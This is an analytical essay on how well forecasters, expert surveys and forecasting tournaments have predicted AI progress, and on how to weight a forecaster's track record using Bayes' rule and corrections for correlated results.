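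Todd offers this as a rule of thumb, and it may not apply to other periods or technologies. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars, which he describes as a snapshot of what major executives were promising in 2017. Of the 18 due by the end of 2025, none had come true by his strict definition of self-driving, and some were seven years overdue. The rule is also more useful for six-month predictions than for longer ones. Multiplying a three-year prediction by 1 to 3 gives a range of three to nine years, which is too wide to help choose between most research plans.

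Amodei's most important prediction is still open. In January 2025, he said AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He considered it strikingly plausible that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That deadline has not passed, but several of his other predictions can be graded already:

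| Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 | Direction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Strong results on tests of professional work | Right | Roughly on time |
| AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic together reached this in July | Right | On time for the two combined |
| Investment in computing grows towards a trillion dollars | Spending has run ahead of his projections | Right | Somewhat too late |
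| Open models fade | The best are only months behind the leading closed models | Wrong | Does not apply |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | None so far | Open | Open |

The grade for his revenue prediction is generous if he meant a single company, because the largest, Anthropic, had annualized revenue of around $65 billion in September.

Aschenbrenner's error about open models matters more than his others because much of his policy advice depends on that prediction. He argued that the United States could keep a lasting advantage by protecting the secrets of its AI companies. If rivals can download a nearly equivalent model a few months later, secrecy preserves that advantage for only those months. The best models are still closed, but he expected the gap between closed and open models to widen.

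### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks and too low on revenue. Her 2026 forecasts have so far been too low on both. In January, AI could complete about half of programming tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, which implies a doubling about every five months. By early March she thought this was clearly too low. She also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $110 billion in annualised revenue by December, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone were close to that by July.

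Planned Obsolescence also carried her forecasts for ten specific tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five easier tasks by the end of 2026, and about 20% for each of five harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she graded them in August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at a newly released game: not done |
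| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper worthy of a top journal: ambiguous |

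It is unclear whether AI could write the mathematics paper. AI had proved new theorems, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough. Cotra was thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made the forecast, and she considers the forecast beaten in spirit.

She concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. If "faster" refers to speed, the ratio of actual to predicted wait is about 0.67 to 0.77. The number of completed tasks is weak evidence for this. Her probabilities imply that AI would be expected to complete five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. If the chance of AI completing a given unfinished task is the same each month, she should have expected three or four by mid-August. The actual number was between two and four. The main evidence for faster progress comes from mathematics, where AI completed, or nearly completed,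 the hard task within seven months.

Cotra also cautions that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at those. She therefore did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the 10% she had given in January to AI almost fully automating AI research by the end of 2026.

### Brooks's dated scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He expected most of the developments to come later than the industry did, and he gave most of his dates as "no earlier than".

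He was right that the industry's promised timelines were too short. He predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027, and some readers called him a pessimist. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He also predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks would not arrive before 2028, and he says there is still no reliable demonstration of even one of those tasks.

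A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the event comes before 2028, so it is correct even if the event comes in 2090 or never. Brooks deserves more credit than the executives who named earlier dates, but a correct forecast of this kind doesn't show that he knows when the event will happen. He says that several of his successful dates were far too optimistic as guesses of when the events would happen.

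His clearest forecast in the other direction was that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. In his January 2025 update, he wrote that Waymo offered what looked and felt like this in San Francisco, eight years earlier than he had predicted. The wait after his forecast was about six years instead of at least 14, a ratio of 0.43 or less.

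Brooks does not accept this as a failure, because the cars can call on remote staff when they get stuck. During a power cut in December 2025, many Waymos blocked junctions while they waited for a person to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. His objection is reasonable, since the companies had promised cars that needed no such help. But many passengers and city planners would care more about whether a driverless taxi turned up.

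Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, now counts services with remote staff when judging another of his taxi forecasts, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. This makes the forecast easier to disprove, but he is confident in it because Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. If he used the same definition for the San Francisco service, he would have to conclude that the date he predicted for it was much too late.

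His best-known success is a prediction that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers on it. He identifies it as large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, whose key paper appeared in 2017. The date fits well, though he calls it lucky. But large language models are a form of deep learning, so he is counting deep learning's continued rise as the arrival of its successor. He also did not foresee which technology it would be, and as late as January 2023 he thought it might combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

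Brooks does record his own errors. He thought an assistant that could hold long-term context without falling into repeated patterns would be on the market in 2025, and now says he was too optimistic.

### What Marcus got right and what events have overtaken

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus sorted his forecasts by confidence. He was highly confident that there would be no AGI that year, that AI agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses, and that AI would replace few if any radiologists. In a later post, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

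His prediction about AGI deserves credit, because Musk had publicly predicted the opposite. Many of the others were easier. He predicted that hallucinations, copyright lawsuits, weak regulation or modest profits would continue, so a forecaster who assumed no change would have got them right too. Sixteen out of 17 is a good record, but that forecaster would have done almost as well.

He was less successful at predicting change. With medium confidence, he wrote that 2025 could well be the year the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's rose sharply instead. He had also doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round in 2024, and admits he was "flat out wrong about investors".

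Marcus's view of technical progress has been less accurate. At the end of 2024 he wrote that comments from industry insiders appeared to confirm his 2022 prediction that gains from just making models larger would start to run out. Todd reports that all four main drivers of progress, including the initial training of large models, have kept working since. Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt's forecast proved wrong within about fourteen months.

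Marcus has also named tasks that would count against him if AI could do them. Marcus (2022) offered Musk a $100,000 bet on whether AI would reach AGI by 2029. He defined AGI as passing at least three of five tests. Two were explaining what is going on in a film and reliably answering questions about a novel (The Next Web, 2022). The other three were cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI now finds new proofs that pass such checks, so it can probably pass the last test now or will soon, but it has not passed the kitchen test.

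A later bet, between Marcus and the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, is still open. It covers ten tasks, agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* None involves physical work, and four push the limits of the most capable humans. In September 2026 Marcus said that AI had solved approximately none of them. He had also predicted that no system would solve more than four by the end of 2025. An assessment by jessicata graded that prediction "correct", but added that AI could perhaps pass the reading test. A reader thought that a model from late 2025 could probably also write the 10,000 lines of code.

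After OpenAI released mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system could be a real step towards AGI or could have no use outside subjects where a computer can check the answer. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its method or failure rate. The objection is reasonable but narrower than his earlier one. He had called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics a fantasy, and he now questions whether success in mathematics will extend to anything else.

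### How scorecards treat near misses

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year. It has graded 69 of them since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if partial successes get half credit. This choice mattered most for the 2025 predictions, which had two hits, five partial successes and three misses, for a rate of 20% or 45%.

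AI Forecast Ledger grades each settled forecast as either a hit or a miss. By September 2026, it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, with one hit and four misses.

AI Forecast Ledger counts Amodei's prediction about code as a miss. The State of AI Report gives half credit when a result approaches a threshold without crossing it, so under its rule the prediction would earn half a point if AI was writing most of the code, but less than 90%, by September 2025. That half point would raise AI Forecast Ledger's success rate from 20% to 30%.

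The State of AI Report does not give half credit to predictions that come true late. It defines a partial success as the right event at the wrong size, the right trend through the wrong company, or a threshold that was nearly reached. In 2018, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It marked this as a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. It also marked as a miss a 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, although this later happened.

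The reason given for this strictness is that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing. The rule prevents forecasters from extending their deadlines, but it also hides how late the event was. The chip prediction took about four years to come true instead of one, the same ratio of actual to predicted time as Simon and Newell's chess prediction. Readers who saw only the word "miss" would not know whether the prediction had been wrong by three years or would never come true.

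Hit-or-miss grading can also rank forecasters badly when they give probabilities. In late 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. jessicata marked this false, but AI solved one about nine months after the deadline. Todd put the chance of such a breakthrough by December 2027 at only 7%. McLau's forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, and Todd's has 0.86. McLau's forecast would have been far more useful than Todd's to someone planning for 2026.

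In its one hit, AI Forecast Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with predicting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold standard that July. But Yudkowsky had put the chance at only 16% or more, in a disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had put it at 8%. At those figures, the result favours Yudkowsky by two to one, though it does not show that he expected the medal.

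## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI

The best-known individual predictions are those that other people chose to repeat. Surveys and tournaments avoid that bias because the organisers ask a whole group the same questions and keep every answer. They can still mislead if the group is unusual or the questions are unclear.

### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents, about four times as many as the 2022 survey, because the organisers invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. They kept almost all the questions the same, so an evaluator can compare the surveys, although most of the respondents were different.

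For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose three researchers each think an event has the same chance of happening every year until it happens, and their medians are 10, 20 and 200 years away. The middle median is 20 years. If the analyst averages their probabilities that the event will have happened by each year, the combined forecast takes about 25 years to reach 50%, because the third researcher's low probabilities reduce the average.

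The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date moved from 2060 in the 2022 wave to 2047 in the 2023 wave. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two waves.

Researchers also estimated when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the two questions ought to get similar dates. In 2023 the answers were 69 years apart, about five times the 13 years by which the date for tasks had moved since 2022. Nobody can score either date yet, but quoting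 only one as "what researchers expect" leaves out their very different answer to a similar question.

### Milestones that have already arrived

The surveys also ask about narrower achievements, and some of these have dates that an evaluator can check. Four from the 2016 wave show how uneven the errors were:

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
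| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not met by then |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | About 2026 | Roughly met by ChatGPT in late 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US university mathematics contest | About 2050 | Met by late 2025 |

The researchers' forecasts were about right for poker, too early for the physical task of laundry, and too late for writing and mathematics. Four examples are too few to show how often each kind of error occurred, but applying the same correction to every date, such as subtracting ten years, would have made the laundry forecast worse.

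According to a summary quoted in thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, the combined forecasts in the 2023 wave gave at least a 50% chance that AI would reach several milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch. Coding agents could do work of that kind by 2026, which is compatible with the forecast because "at least 50% by 2028" allows for an earlier date.

### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

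The December 2024 forecast about famous unsolved problems had a median of about 2054, and no alternative reading makes that timing accurate. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the six Millennium Prize problems that were still open. The proof shows that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, the speed of a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can grow without limit in a finite time.

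A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started work. Translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, assigned different versions of the question to different groups and used a coding tool to pass the best ideas between them. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone in the history of mathematics and notes that the paper presents it as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models.

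The result came about 28 years before the median date, so the forecast's timing was wrong even if one argues that AI did not solve the problem alone. That objection would matter if the forecast had missed by a year. Other results followed quickly. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers and another of the seven problems. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

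The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several separately written checkers then accepted it. AI had solved or helped solve two of the six remaining problems within eleven weeks.

In between, on 6 October, OpenAI published a large collection of other results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) explains that the 722 papers form 372 groups of results, and that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the success rate was about 9%. A forecast of how reliably AI solves open problems would need to account for the number of attempts.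 The survey asked only when AI would first solve a famous one, so the failures do not affect the date.

The miss was very large in years but less extreme in probability. A researcher who thought a solution was equally likely every year and had a median of 2054 would have given about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. Most respondents probably put more probability on later years, which would make the result more surprising to them.

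### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament required much more of participants than surveys, which people usually answer quickly and alone. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages. They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

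The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 had answers by mid-2025. Four concerned AI performance. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school students) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
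| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' median forecast for when AI would reach the gold standard at the olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI reached it in July 2025, less than three years after the tournament. That was about a third of the wait the experts expected and about a fifth of the wait the superforecasters expected.

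The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer on all four results. They assigned each result 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give a Bayes factor of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on the same few years of improvement in language models, so together they may be little more evidence than one result, which would favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1.

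The experts' advantage did not hold across all 38 questions, and superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

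Climate technology helps to explain why the experts' lead on AI did not carry over:

| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

On the climate questions, both groups expected faster progress than occurred, and the experts were further off. The AI and climate experts were different people, but both sets expected more change in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on climate, where it was slow. The AI results therefore don't show that experts are better at forecasting technology in general, nor do the climate results show that experts tend to exaggerate.

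Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which such rules predict well. A no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a great deal.

Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks.

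### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

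On most numerical questions, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A planner who consults one expert will therefore see only part of the range. For example, a quarter of the experts thought AI-discovered drugs would earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

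Several of the panel's benchmark forecasts are already out of date:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), end of 2030 | Experts 33% | The same result |
| Longest task AI can do with 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

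Even the most optimistic experts were too cautious about AI progress on FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed 90% about four years before then.

The programming result is less reliable than it looks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025, a level the median expert had expected five years later. According to a note under the post, the set had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth almost seven points and 33% meant five correct answers. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. The forecast was still much too low, but one lucky answer would have changed the score by half of what the experts predicted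 for 2026.

The panelists' starting value for task length was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published its 3.1-hour measurement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

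The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. The length has to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by December, but only every 34 months to go from there to eight hours in the middle of 2030. Some experts may have expected progress to stall, while others may have considered each question separately and not noticed what their answers implied together.

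A wrong starting value can also make a forecast look too slow. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The panelists had seen a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study. Murphy and colleagues note that a later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If that midpoint is right and the figures are comparable, the panelists overestimated growth even though their 4% forecast was too low, because they predicted that use would double and it grew by about 40%.

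### How panelists revised their forecasts in 2026

In its first wave, in summer 2025, the panel rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale invented by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The average expert gave a 28% chance that AI progress would be slow through 2030, with few improvements on current systems, and a 23% chance that it would be rapid.

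The panel answered the question about importance again in April and May 2026. Among people who took part both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', closing about half of the gap between them. However, about 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier rating, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one level.

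The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least nine-tenths of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

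Those dates are easy to misquote because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. An expert who gave the median answers would put the chance by 2050 at only 40% (80% of 50%) and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The dates also measure agreement among panelists, which may come some time after the technology does.

In 2025 the superforecasters tended to expect slightly slower progress than the experts. By spring 2026 they gave earlier dates than the experts for eight-hour tasks and general intelligence. These questions were new, so the answers can't prove that the two groups switched positions. But together with the superforecasters' larger revision on importance, this suggests that they responded more than the experts to the events of the past year.

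### Todd's comparison of the groups

Todd compared the groups in October 2026, after 18 months of faster progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The tournament also found that experts were closer than superforecasters. On most LEAP questions, those two groups gave similar forecasts, so choosing one over the other would have corrected only a small part of their shared error.

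His comparison has a bias that is hard to avoid. He wrote in October, and several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, so they could already have proved too low but not yet too high. His own forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by December may still prove too optimistic. The bias can't explain the results on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI had passed his end-of-2026 forecasts a year early.

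Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on gross domestic product (GDP) or employment by now, and there have been none. They deserve some credit, because many people were predicting rapid disruption. But simply assuming no change would have given the same forecast, so their success is weak evidence that they understand how AI will affect the economy.

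People with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2019 and 2023. The share has since fallen to 7%, and the median expert expects it to stay close to that until 2040. Some panelists blamed AI, and others blamed general economic conditions.

Driverless taxis will also test how quickly capability turns into use. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped to run LEAP, expected them to make 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. In the Forecasting Research Institute interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland compared AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy regulators in each. If he is right, the caution that led superforecasters to underestimate the speed of progress on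 benchmarks will make their adoption forecasts more accurate, as it did for hydrogen.

### Why the forecasts were late

One cause was a reluctance to abandon an older, slower trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains how this affected her forecast of the length of the longest task that AI could complete about half the time. That length had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She suspected that growth had sped up but was unsure, so she raised her median only to 24 hours. Doubling every four months from the release of the leading model in November 2025 would have given about 46 hours, above her 80th percentile of 40 hours.

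The LEAP panelists' doubling time of seven months also matches the older trend. Their choice was more reasonable than it looks now, because trends do slow down, a year of fast growth is a short record, and the measurements were very noisy. The model that made Cotra reconsider had an estimated task length of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A forecaster who can't tell which trend will continue should give a range wide enough to include both, and Cotra's was slightly too narrow.

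Extending benchmark scores in a straight line, in percentage points, was another cause of the underestimates, and this can be tested on FrontierMath. The best score rose from 2% in late November 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in percentage points gives about 66% by September 2026, 28 points below the actual 94%. Extending it in log-odds gives about 88%. The panel made its forecast in summer 2025, before most of this rise, so the calculation doesn't show what panelists should have predicted then. Forecasters also underestimated task lengths and company revenue, which have no upper limit, so the scale can't be the whole explanation.

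In mathematics, forecasters also expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and discovering something new. Todd says this was one reason he gave only a 7% chance of a major breakthrough by December 2027. Mayland was also wary of comparing the two, because Millennium Prize problems take people many years of thought. He relied more on an early 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. He put the chance of a solution by 2030 at 40%, about twice the median for either experts or superforecasters, and suspected that many of them had not seen the remark.

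Selection bias is a less likely cause of the timing errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field. That would make the forecast dates too early, but the main errors on benchmarks and mathematics were dates that were too late.

Some forecasts look late because of how the question was worded. LEAP asked for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The question resolves as yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognises the solution. The institute does so only if the proof has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland noticed this rule and gave a 2% chance for 2027. The institute recognised the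 only earlier solution after seven years. A similar delay would put recognition of the Navier–Stokes proof in 2033, so even the 2030 question could resolve as no.

The researchers surveyed in December 2024 seem not to have been shown such a rule, so it can't explain their median of 2054. The LEAP experts were shown the rule and gave a 60% chance by 2040, which implies a median in the late 2030s. That is earlier than the researchers' median even with the extra delay, although the LEAP question also counted substantial assistance. For the 2027 deadline, a strict scorer will give Mayland's 2% forecast an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI will have solved the problem more than a year earlier.

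## What a track record says about a forecaster's worldview

People who study forecasting records often want to know whose view of AI to trust on questions that nobody can check yet, such as whether advanced AI will escape human control. A worldview is a set of linked beliefs about how AI develops. Because those beliefs produce many forecasts, an observer can judge them by the forecasts that have already resolved. How much the resolved forecasts reveal depends on how far rival forecasts differed and how many separate surprises the record contains.

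### Turning a record into a weight

To apply Bayes' rule to a whole record, the observer multiplies together the ratios of the probabilities that the two views gave to each result:

new odds = old odds × ratio for result 1 × ratio for result 2 × …

Every ratio after the first should use the probabilities each view would have given after learning the earlier results. If the results are independent, these are the same as the original probabilities.

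On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, an observer who started with equal confidence in the experts and the superforecasters, and who treated the results as independent, would update as follows, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute:

| Result | Ratio favouring experts | Product so far | Confidence in experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2.3 | 2.3 | 70% |
| MMLU | 3.5 | 8.0 | 89% |
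| QuALITY | 2.2 | 17 | 95% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 3.7 | 65 | 98% |

But the four results share a cause. Suppose both groups had been certain that any AI able to win olympiad gold would also achieve the other three. The probability of all four would then equal the probability of gold, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The whole record would favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, and the observer's confidence would reach only 79%.

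The groups may also have disagreed about how closely the questions were linked. If the experts had considered them independent, they would have given the combination of four results a probability of 0.2%. If the superforecasters had thought that gold implied the rest, they would have given it 2.3%, and the results would favour the superforecasters by 11 to 1. There is no sign that the groups thought this way, but we can't tell from separate probabilities even which group the combined record favours. Organisers would need to ask about combinations of results as well.

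Another reason to treat all of these figures as illustrative is that they describe groups. Suppose half the members of a group gave each result 40%, the other half gave each 10%, and everyone thought the results were independent. The group's average for each result is 25%, which implies a 0.4% chance of all four. Averaging the members' own probabilities for all four gives 1.3%, more than three times as much. The results would also favour the first half of the group over the second by 256 to 1, a much larger ratio than that between experts and superforecasters. An observer with access to individual forecasts would do better to weight forecasters individually than by whether they are experts or superforecasters.

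Some questions can provide strong evidence in only one direction. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (99% against 91%). It would take about 26 noes on independent questions with the same forecasts to offset one yes.

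### Why one history contains few tests

Economists face the same difficulty when they compare forecasters across many countries. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) notes that a common shock, such as the global financial crisis, affects forecast errors in many countries, though not equally. A forecaster who happened to be pessimistic in 2008 could have looked skilled in dozens of countries because of a single judgement.

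A forecaster who does well on many variables in one period may have made one good call about a factor that moved them all, as Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) point out in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* The paper divides forecast errors into a part that comes from common factors and a part specific to each variable, then compares forecasters after controlling for the common factors. This method requires a large number of variables, so nobody could use it on four AI questions.

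A simple formula shows how quickly shared causes use up the evidence. If *n* questions all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent questions:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, four questions provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. Twenty provide as much as 1.9, and even a thousand provide less than two would. The average ratio in the tournament was about 2.8, so as a rough adjustment the four results would favour the experts by 2.8^1.6, or about 5 to 1.

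Ignoring the correlation can also make luck look like skill. Suppose a forecaster does well on four tests, each with a 10% chance of doing that well by luck. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such results, puts the chance of the whole record at 1.8%. But *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) points out that the method assumes the tests are independent. If one event decided all four, the correct figure is still 10%. The Bonferroni correction, a cautious alternative that multiplies the smallest figure by the number of tests, gives 40%. The paper uses a different rule that stays valid when the tests are correlated.

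Adding more benchmarks from the same years therefore helps much less than adding another period, and AI forecasting has had only a few periods with good records. Forecasters' errors also differed in direction between those periods. On the Metaculus questions that Dillon examined in 2021, forecasters had, if anything, expected faster progress than occurred. In the 2022 tournament and on the 2025 panel, forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. An observer who weighted people by their record in 2021 would have given more influence to those who expected slow progress, just before the years in which they did worst.

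### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The experts and superforecasters in the tournament disagreed most about how dangerous AI is. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI risk forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, where extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If accurate forecasters tended to hold one of these views, their track records would be a reason to prefer it.

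The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their forecasts of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Keeping only the most accurate participants would leave the typical forecast of risk about the same.

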